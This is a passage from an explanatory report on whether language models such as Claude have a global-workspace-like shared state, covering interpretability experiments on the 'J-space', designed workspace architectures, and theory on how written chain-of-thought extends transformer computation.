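These swaps might have worked equally well with any other representation of a spider, so the researchers tested whether the J-space is special. They found a vector for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging Claude's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space component typically made up 10% to 15% of that vector's variance. Swapping only that component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The remainder therefore seems to influence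 the answer mostly through the J-space.

In Claude, the direction that disposes the model to say "spider" also leads it to the number of legs. This kind of reuse seemed to be missing in the experiments of Balesni and colleagues. But they had taught their models new facts, whereas Claude had learned about spiders in pretraining, so Claude might still fail their test.

When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens listed 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Claude was therefore calculating with these intermediate results, not just passing them on to the output. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

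### One representation with many uses

A workspace should make the same content available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same edit, swapping "France" for "China", in sentences about the country's capital, main language and continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

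The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of them, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked best with countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials, and it worked in none of the 48 trials with number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single tokens. Either way, the evidence for broadcast is much stronger for some kinds of content than for others.

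The same representations also control what Claude reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the J-lens listed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped that representation for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some link to speech is expected. The researchers therefore also built vectors for whole concepts, by recording Claude's activity just before it responded to requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component held a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%.

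The weights suggest how this content spreads. In the middle layers, the next layer's perceptron responds roughly ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction, but shows no such preference for the directions in which individual neurons write their output. Certain attention heads also specialise in carrying J-space content to later positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly and faithfully, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Claude's prediction of the next token changed at only 5% of positions, so these heads mainly affect what the J-space contains, but Claude relies on them heavily to describe its own state. When the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while Claude was reading a question about implanted thoughts, it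 named the concept up to 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time without these heads.

### What Claude does without the J-space

Global workspace theory predicts that well-practised tasks don't need the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages whose language was obvious but never stated, along with several tasks that depended on the language. Throughout the question, they replaced the language's J-lens vector with another language's. The results for a Spanish passage, with "French" swapped in, were as follows.

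| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

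All of these tasks require information about the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space at similar rates in each. But Claude used the J-space representation only when it had to name the language or work something out from it. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to those questions on essentially every trial and had little effect on the other two tasks.

In another experiment, the line length appeared in the J-space only when Claude was asked about it. Claude can continue a text with fixed line lengths and break each line in the right place, so it must somehow track how many characters a line has. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65. The same change switched its answer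 from F to S when they asked for the number's first letter, but it did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

In a broader test, the researchers removed J-space content. At every position, across a range of layers, they deleted the state's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared tokens that Claude was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. The heaviest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero but changed Claude's predictions on ordinary text much less.

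The researchers tested 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation barely affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, found answers in a passage, judged whether a text was positive or negative, judged whether a sentence was acceptable English, or picked the odd one out. The ablated model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, a simple cipher, trivia questions and two-hop questions.

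Some of the predictions the ablation changed on ordinary text come close to what this report means by context integration. Claude had been using the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, none of which the text stated at that point. After the ablation, it still wrote plausible continuations, but they were generic and didn't fit the context.

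Trivia is hard to classify as either reasoning or routine. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space, yet the ablation badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a standard trivia test. Claude still did well on multiple-choice questions, which also test knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between recognising an answer and producing it. Perhaps the J-space matters when a model has to recall a fact without seeing it among the options, even if the question has only one step. The damaged tasks also generally require longer or less predictable answers, so some of them may be more sensitive to any disturbance. The language swaps avoid this problem because they change one piece of information and leave the rest of the model intact.

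On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ablation did far less damage when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Once it has written "21", later positions can read the number from the text. Each new step then needs only a short calculation, whereas answering at once requires the whole chain in one pass.

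The J-space also plays a part in cognitive control, which *What LLMs lack* lists as a weakness. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. When they deleted "France" from the J-space's early layers, Claude could still name the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Suppressing another country as a control had a much smaller effect. To avoid an obvious answer, Claude evidently has to represent that answer in a form it can act against.

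### Layers, capacity and ignition

The J-space plays this role only in the middle layers. Below about layer 38, the J-lens produces mostly noise, and above about layer 92, it shows little except the next token. In the layers between, the same words tend to stay near the top of the list from one position to the next, as they should if the model keeps representing the same topic. The lower boundary might partly reflect the limits of the J-lens, because a single average matrix is least likely to be accurate in the early layers, which are furthest from the output.

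To estimate capacity, the researchers rebuilt each state from J-lens vectors and counted how many they could add before another one helped no more than a random direction. The typical number was about 25, but many of those vectors represent aspects of the same idea. When Claude read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far were in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When all 80 words were animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including those Claude had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

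A store this small might help explain why the other models that Detkov and colleagues studied could follow a single chain of facts but failed when each step had several possible continuations. Another experiment with Claude also suggests that its capacity is limited. The researchers had it copy a sentence while thinking about two things at once. When the two were fruit and farm animals, they appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But when Claude had to think about fruit and work out 3² − 2, the two almost never appeared at the same token, and the share of trials in which the answer reached the top five J-lens words fell from 95% to 72%. Calculating seemed to crowd out other content more than thinking about a second topic did.

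The remaining prediction concerns ignition, or all-or-none entry into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues created ambiguous words by mixing the input vectors of two countries, e_A and e_B:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the model's state lay along the line from its state for pure B to its state for pure A. In the early layers, this position moved smoothly with α. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other as α rose. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the J-space component had settled on one country by halfway through the network in most trials, while the rest of the state often had not.

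This measurement doesn't rely on the J-lens, so it gives independent evidence that something changes around layer 38. It is weaker evidence for ignition, because the transition sharpened from roughly layer 21 to layer 42, and the rest of the model's activity eventually settled on one country too. Any network that sorts inputs into categories may develop sharp boundaries between them, even without competition for a shared store. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect mirrors ignition in the brain.

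### How close it comes to a global workspace

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the search, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Both have limited capacity, supply many processes with the same content and support deliberate reasoning while routine processing goes on elsewhere. They find it especially interesting that the J-space emerged from training, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may both develop a workspace because it solves a common problem. Their theory predicts a separate set of workspace neurons in the brain, but they don't regard one as essential. In Claude, the same units carry J-space content and everything else.

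The differences between Claude and the brain that Dehaene and Naccache emphasise most concern time. Transformers lack the loops that sustain activity in the brain, and Claude keeps no episodic memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache grant that successive layers could partly substitute for successive moments in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues argue more precisely that a network with N layers and no loops can do anything a recurrent network can do in N steps. To think for more steps than it has layers, Claude has to write something and read it back.

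Claude has less need to keep information active, because attention lets it retrieve what it computed at earlier positions. The J-space still seems to help it connect information across a gap. At the suggestion of Dehaene and Naccache, Anthropic tested sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.

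A second commentary, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, questions how unified the J-space is. Butlin and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
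- **A global workspace.** The stream also has the structure that the theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

They consider only the first claim well supported. The J-lens finds representations by their influence on later words, but those representations could have little else in common. One group might help with arithmetic and another with creative writing, each through its own mechanisms. There is some evidence for a stream. The J-space has limited capacity, earlier contents shape later ones in multi-step arithmetic, and certain attention heads carry J-space content in particular. But the capacity estimate depends on an imperfect tool, and the results for the attention heads are averages, which would look the same if each head carried only part of the J-space. Nobody has yet worked out how a representation gets into the J-space, so we can't tell whether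 the J-space's current contents influence what enters next.

On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules, which makes it less clear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace" and doubt that an artificial system must copy every feature of the human one.

The difference between a set and a stream matters for context integration. A privileged set is enough to pass "spider" from one lookup to the next, but the pharmacist has to consider several facts together. The J-lens can't easily settle whether Claude combines facts in this way within its J-space. It might list "kidney", "drug" and "dose" without showing how the model relates them. It also has vectors only for single tokens, so it misses many longer words and phrases. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant from passages that lead up to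 a given word, which handles some of these cases. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude's answer for the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" in which they store intermediate results. He had already suspected this, because a model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the result of each step somewhere, and because it is efficient for many circuits to use the same direction for the same concept. He expects that a model may store a result some other way when only one circuit needs it. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, so the finding doesn't depend on something peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's training. He is less sure of the finer claims about layers, capacity and broadcast, which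 he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

Research with other methods also points to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues cite Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, who identified a "synergistic core" there, in which components jointly carry information that none carries alone. The layers before and after it are more redundant, a pattern that Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues also connect to global workspace theory. In models that process images as well as text, a small group of attention heads in the middle layers controls both which part of an image the model attends to and what it reports looking at. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that these heads do a similar job to the ones that carry J-space content in Claude. Neither result tests the J-space directly, but the synergistic core is useful evidence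 because it was found with a method that doesn't start from words the model might say.

All this counts against the idea that a designer has to build a shared state into a model. The J-space was already present in Claude after pretraining, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in pretraining it appears, whether it forms gradually or suddenly, or whether much smaller models have one.

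## Systems built with a workspace on purpose

If general intelligence needs a workspace, then adding one to a system that lacks it should make the system more capable with the same resources. Researchers have built workspaces inside single networks, between separate networks and in software that surrounds a language model. Most of these systems are small, and few comparisons between systems with and without a workspace hold resources constant.

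### Shared slots inside a network

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced the direct exchange between positions in a transformer with a few shared memory slots. They treated each position as a specialist, and they also tried the slots in networks made of separate modules. At every layer or time step, information passes through the slots in two attention steps:

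1. The specialists compete to write. Each slot forms a query from its current contents, and each specialist offers a key and a value. If M holds the slots and R holds the specialists' states, the new content is softmax((M Q)(R K)ᵀ / √d) R V, where Q, K and V are learned matrices and d is the width of the keys. In one version every specialist gets some weight, and in another only the few with the highest scores can write. A gate then mixes the new content with the old.
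2. All the specialists read. Each one forms a query, compares it with keys from the slots and adds a weighted sum of the slots' values to its own state.

What a slot already holds affects what it takes in next, so the design has a form of state-dependent selection. It also takes less computation than direct exchange. For an image cut into 256 patches, ordinary attention makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons, while writing to eight slots and reading from them takes 2 × 8 × 256 = 4,096. Text is harder to handle because a model that generates it must not see later tokens, so Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position. If the model had to write each version afresh from all the earlier text, the number of comparisons would again grow with the square of the text's length.

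Most of the tests involved images or video. In one, four-layer transformers learned from 50,000 images to tell whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The version with a workspace learned faster than an ordinary transformer and became more accurate. The same happened with questions about coloured shapes. On CATER, a set of videos in which the model must locate an object that may be hidden under another, the best workspace model scored 71.3% and the ordinary transformer 70.8%. Results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, so this gain is hardly distinguishable from noise. Goyal and colleagues also trained a modular network on 36 pairs of Atari games, one game after the other. With a workspace, its median score was 1.13 times as high on the first game and 1.11 times on the second.

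The most informative result comes from a model that predicts the paths of bouncing balls. Ideally, the model represents each ball separately, and a separation score of 1 means it does so perfectly.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

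The model did worse with two slots than with no workspace, and with ten it lost nearly all the benefit. A larger workspace was clearly worse here, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a workspace of any size could support efficient sharing. The result supports the practical case for a narrow hub, at least for this task, but a designer has to find the right width.

Two control experiments suggest that the slots do more than add computation. A transformer that repeated its attention step in every layer did worse than the workspace model on the questions about shapes, and a workspace that was reset at every layer learned more slowly. Extra parameters don't explain the results either, because a transformer with separate weights for each layer scored only 70.2% on CATER. But the comparisons didn't strictly match the amount of computation. For example, the workspace model used narrower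 queries and keys than the ordinary transformer in the triangle test. The experiments were also small, and the triangle test took about six hours on one graphics processor.

Two designs from 2026 bring the idea closer to current language models. *MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) replaces standard attention with a layer that passes information through a central workspace, which draws on a trainable memory of abstract concepts. The layer can reuse weights from a pretrained model. Jahshan and colleagues report that it performs at least as well as standard attention while using less time and memory. Greater efficiency would make the design useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers lack an ability.

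Fountas and colleagues added their Global Key-Value Workspace to pretrained language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes it as selecting components of the key-value cache, writing them to a workspace and broadcasting the result back to all the components. An ordinary transformer can't revise its cache entries, but a broadcast could update the entries for a customer's earlier remark about kidneys once the prescription comes up.

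Huang and Wang say that the workspace improved reasoning, and that selecting fewer components kept much of the benefit with less computation. Unlike in the bouncing-ball experiment, narrowing the workspace didn't improve the answers. Huang and Wang give no figures and name no baseline, so it is unclear whether the models would have gained as much from using the same computation in another way.

### A shared space between networks

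In 2021, Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a workspace that would connect separately trained networks, such as one for images and one for language. Each network has a latent space, a layer of vectors that encodes the important features of its input. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the proposal also requires a shared latent space that learns to translate between the networks. Attention decides which network gets access to it. The system then copies that network's vector into the shared space and immediately broadcasts the vector to all the other networks.

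Devillers and colleagues built part of this design. Huang and Wang explain that Devillers's team left a vision network and a language network unchanged and trained only the mappings between each network and a shared workspace. One training objective was to recover the original representation after translating it into the other medium and back. The system could be trained on this objective with uncaptioned images, so it needed fewer matched pairs of images and text. This data efficiency makes a workspace useful but not necessary.

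Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, used the same approach to carry out a procedure. Their system adds two numbers and reports the last digit of the sum. It has an input module that supplies a digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A small recurrent network, the router, controls which of them exchanges information with the workspace at each step:

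wₜ = g₁ aₜ + g₂ bₜ + g₃ cₜ

Here w is the content of the workspace, a, b and c are what the three modules contribute, and the router's weights g add up to one. To add 3 to 2, the router should load the 2, call the increment module three times and then open the output.

In the first version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen wrote the modules by hand and trained only the router. It found the right sequence for every pair of numbers in the test. A second version, which read the starting digit from a handwritten image and used a trained increment module, reached 90% accuracy.

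They then tested whether the first version could add numbers that were missing from its training. A system might practise adding 1 to 7, for example, then have to add 9. The workspace system did significantly better than both a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) in every condition but one. It was also the smallest of the three. Going by the layer sizes, the router has roughly 70,000 parameters and the transformer about 150,000. Its internal states showed that it was counting, since it took longer to reach an answer when it had more to add. The other two models went almost directly to an answer they had memorised.

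The comparison favours the workspace, however, because the system started with a module that could already add one. It only had to learn how many times to use that module, whereas the baselines had to learn addition from examples. Even in the second version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained the increment module by supplying the correct sequence of steps. The transformer also received no intermediate totals as input. Since Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen compare the workspace to a written scratchpad, a transformer that could write down each total and read it back would have been a fairer baseline.

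The router also falls short of the theory because it receives the number to add but not the contents of the workspace, so those contents can't influence which module it calls next. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest giving the router access to them as an extension.

### Workspaces around language models

Programmers have built software modelled on global workspace theory since the 1990s. An early example, CMattie, scheduled university seminars by reading and sending messages. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard such systems as too simple and limited to reveal much. Language models make far more capable modules possible, with written text as the workspace.

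Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, describes a framework of this kind called Global Workspace Agents. The motivation is that two identical language models that reply to each other tend to fall into repetitive agreement. Shang's framework therefore gives separate roles to several agents (language models with their own instructions), and they work in a repeating cycle:

1. An attention agent reads the recent context and retrieves relevant material from long-term memory.
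2. A generator proposes several different thoughts, and a critic gives each a score from −5 to +5.
3. A further agent picks one thought, taking the scores into account without having to follow them, and decides whether to answer or think again.
4. The software adds the chosen thought to a short-term memory, which all the agents see in the next cycle.

To prevent repetition, the framework adjusts the generator's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is:

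T = T₀ + α e^(−βH)

T₀ is the normal temperature, and α and β are constants. H is meant to measure the variety of recent thoughts, so the temperature rises when variety falls. But Shang calculates H from how evenly the latest thought is spread across several clusters of meaning. A new idea that clearly belonged to one cluster would also produce a low H, and the system would raise the temperature as if its thoughts had stagnated. Shang provides code and detailed instructions for each agent, but no task, baseline or experimental result that might show whether this matters in practice.

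Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents already come close to having a workspace. Their conditions are stricter than the list of four in some respects. The workspace must maintain and manipulate its contents, partly to keep them coherent, and what enters must depend on both the workspace's own state and the strength of the modules' signals. The agents in Smallville have a central store that supports reflection and planning. But that store holds their observations, beliefs, desires and plans together, so they have no clearly separate modules. Everything an agent processes also enters the store without competing for a place, although retrieval limits what comes out.

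Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose dividing the store into modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all working in parallel. At regular intervals, a function would select 50 items for the central workspace. Ten would be the most noticeable observations, and the other 40 would be the beliefs, desires and plans that ranked highest for importance, recency and relevance. The workspace would form plans, choose actions and send results back to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans. Another function could remove older items that no longer scored well enough.

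They describe these changes as technically trivial, since none requires retraining the language model. Their argument is about what would make a system conscious, and they don't claim that the new agent would perform better than the old one, so the proposal is no evidence that a workspace improves ability. But it does suggest an inexpensive experiment, which would compare the two agents on the same long tasks, using the same language model and the same number of calls to it.

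### Does the workspace do the work?

Even if a system with a workspace performs better, its designers may be wrong about the reason. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give an example with two modules. The first tracks who holds each object, and the second tracks where each person is. When someone asks where the football is, the first module could send the holder's name, and the second could look up where that person is. He and Wu call this recombination, which is what the theory describes. But if the first module has learned to work out the location itself, it could send the finished answer for the second to pass on, which they call relay. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and cutting the connection ruins it in both, so neither measure can distinguish recombination from relay.

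In their central test, He and Wu replace the message from one input with the message from another. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer after the swap shows what the receiving module does with the message.

| What the receiving module does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
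| Passes on a finished answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

He and Wu first tried this test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it was correct in all 4,096 cases. The full protocol also switches the broadcast off, changes what the receiving module looks up, and checks whether one message can serve several receivers.

They then applied it to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, and the model mixes the messages into one broadcast that all the modules receive. The four main models answered 98% of the questions that required both memories. Switching off the broadcast lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one memory.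 After a transplant, 97.2% of answers matched what recombination predicts, compared with 0.4% before.

The broadcast worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In another version, one message went to three modules that held information about locations, colours and access rights. All three combined it correctly with their own information in 84% of cases.

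A designed workspace can therefore work as the theory predicts, but the design doesn't guarantee it. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture on different data. One relayed the answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512. In another pair of models, a single module could read all the facts, and the output could read the workspace directly. These models answered every question correctly, but their modules hardly used the broadcast because the one that could read all the facts carried out both lookups itself. Without the broadcast, the models still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right, and a transplanted broadcast changed none of their answers.

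Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is if the model has a substitute for it. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them to work with either one. With the workspace removed, the models got only 22 and 6 fewer of 512 answers right. Yet a transplanted message switched 76 and 134 answers to the ones that recombination predicts, so both models were using the workspace when it was available.

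He and Wu also found recombination in a workspace with slots like those of Goyal and colleagues, and in a model whose modules sent messages directly to one another. Recombination persisted when every message had a fixed, equal weight, with no competition to enter the broadcast. Modules can therefore combine their knowledge without a central hub, or through a hub that has no competition for entry. This counts against the idea that integration needs every part of the architecture that global workspace theory describes, at least for questions that combine two facts.

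### Why leading models have no known designed workspace

No developer of a leading language model has said publicly that it built a workspace into its model. These models can write software and carry out long tasks, so a designed workspace can't be necessary for anything they already do. It might still be necessary for things they can't do. Whether it is depends partly on why developers have left it out.

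One possible reason is that general learning makes an added workspace redundant. Attention already lets each position use information from the whole context available to it, and Anthropic found that a shared state forms in Claude through training alone. He and Wu's models with a single well-informed module learned to do without the workspace. A transformer resembles that module, because it can look up one fact and use the result to look up the next, so it might also learn to do without a workspace that a developer added. The very small gain on CATER also fits this explanation.

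But trained models sometimes rely on a workspace they could do without. In four of He and Wu's other models, the module that gave the answer could read both memories and could have worked alone, yet switching off the broadcast lowered scores by 75 percentage points. The argument from redundancy also assumes that the state formed through training is as good as a designed one. Claude's J-space has a small capacity, and the models that Detkov and colleagues tested struggled when each step had several possible continuations. A better workspace might help with such problems.

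The other explanation is that nobody has properly tested the idea at scale. AFGW has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the modest *TokEval* model, and the addition system is smaller still. He and Wu mention that Goyal and colleagues also tried predicting the next word, but an experiment on that scale is weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens. The Global Key-Value Workspace comes closer because it uses pretrained language models, but adding a workspace after pretraining is a different test from training a model with one from the start. A developer would have to risk an expensive training run to find out, and a company that tried and failed might never publish the result.

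Expense is a weaker excuse for the agent frameworks, since anyone with access to a strong language model can build one. If a workspace were the main thing these models lacked, a well-designed framework should improve them greatly without retraining. Neither Shang nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report such an improvement, but they didn't measure performance, so this is more an absence of evidence than a negative result.

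Researchers could separate the two explanations by training pairs of language models at several sizes, one with a workspace and one without, using the same data and computing power. If general learning makes the workspace redundant, both its advantage and the effect of transplanted messages should shrink as the models grow. If the advantage holds or grows, the lack of large trials becomes the better explanation.

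For now, a purpose-built workspace seems more likely to be redundant for tasks in which all the relevant facts are already in the context window, because attention can reach them and training can teach a model to combine them. The case for redundancy is weaker when a system has to sustain and revise a state over a long task. AFGW clears its workspace at every token, and the addition system runs for only 20 steps, so neither tests whether a system can do this.

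## Models that reread their own written reasoning

A language model can carry a state through a long task without an added workspace by writing the state down and reading it back. Many current models do this in a chain of thought before they answer a hard question. This loop lets a network do calculations that it could not finish in a single forward pass. But each token carries very little information, and the model rereads its mistakes along with its results.

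### Why writing adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define exactly what each layer can read. In simplified form, the state at layer ℓ and position i is

h(ℓ, i) = f( h(ℓ−1, i), attention to h(ℓ−1, j) for j ≤ i )

Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a hidden result can move forward through the text but not back to lower layers. Suppose an 80-layer model works out at layer 60 that Russ is married to Hay. At the next position, layers 61 to 80 can use this to look up where Hay was born, but the first 60 layers can't. If the second lookup finishes at layer 75, only five layers remain for a third. The model's longest internal chain of dependent steps is therefore limited to 80 layers, however much text it reads.

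If the model writes "Hay", however, the word enters at the first layer of the next position, and all 80 layers can work on it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in effective depth, in proportion to the number of tokens written. A thousand tokens give the 80-layer model up to 80,000 layers of dependent computation. Writing the word also makes it available to every layer at every later position, including layers earlier than the ones that produced it.

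A written token can carry much less information than a hidden state, though. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers holds at most 131,072 bits, so the model would have to write about 7,900 tokens to match the vector's capacity. The higher layers can still read earlier hidden states through the key-value cache, so only information that has to be processed again from the first layer must pass through the written token. Whether 17 bits are enough for that depends on how compactly the model can express its state.

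### Tracking a ball under five cups

Some states are very compact. For example, a ball might be under cup 2 in a row of five cups. Someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step is trivial.

| Cups swapped | Position the model reads | Position it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
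| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |

This is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them:

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ)

Here q is the ball's position, σ is the latest swap, and δ is the rule. Recording which of five positions the ball is in takes only 2.3 bits, so a single token is more than enough. The same small calculation works for any number of swaps.

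A model that must answer at once can't work through the swaps one at a time if there are more swaps than layers. It could instead combine neighbouring pairs of swaps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of layers is fixed, so this method also fails once there are enough swaps.

### What transformers can compute with and without writing

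Merrill and Sabharwal prove theorems that formalize this intuition. They express the number of steps a transformer writes as a function of its input length n, and describe what it can compute using standard complexity classes. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of n. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

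| Steps written | What transformers can compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | They can't simulate every finite automaton |
| About log n | Only problems in L | They can't decide in general whether a directed network has a path between two points |
| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can | They can follow the cups for any number of swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | They can solve systems of linear equations |

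The impossibility results assume that certain complexity classes differ, which most theorists believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared. For automata, they assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n. The positive results need slight changes to the standard transformer, including a more flexible way of rescaling its vectors. A 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

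Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. According to the survey, the transformer uses these tokens to keep track of the machine's state and memory. It doesn't copy out the whole memory at each step. Attention can add up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position. Each token can therefore be small even when the full state is large, because the model can rebuild the state from the whole record.

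Feng and colleagues reach similar conclusions for two ordinary mathematical tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. They use whole numbers modulo a prime, so that each number is a single token. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, they prove that no transformer of fixed depth can answer every such problem without writing intermediate steps, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. They then construct transformers of fixed size that solve both tasks by writing out the steps. The arithmetic transformer needs only five layers with five attention heads each. On each line it does one operation and copies the rest. For example, it turns (7 + 5) ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7) into 12 ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7) and continues until it reaches 3.

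A construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on a million examples per task. Models with three layers and a stream 256 numbers wide were almost perfect when they wrote out their steps. Models with up to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. The three-layer model also did well on arithmetic expressions with 16 to 18 operations after training on expressions with at most 15. So the loop works in a very small network if the training data includes the steps.

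Writing helps real models even where the theorems don't require it, and the practical limit on what they can compute without writing seems much tighter than the theoretical one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for the total of a list of words. Adding a list of numbers is easy to do in parallel, so the theorems don't rule out an immediate answer. But no model that had to answer directly could reliably handle more than six words, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, but R1, a version trained to reason in writing, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, with at least 80% of answers correct.

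### The argument that errors compound

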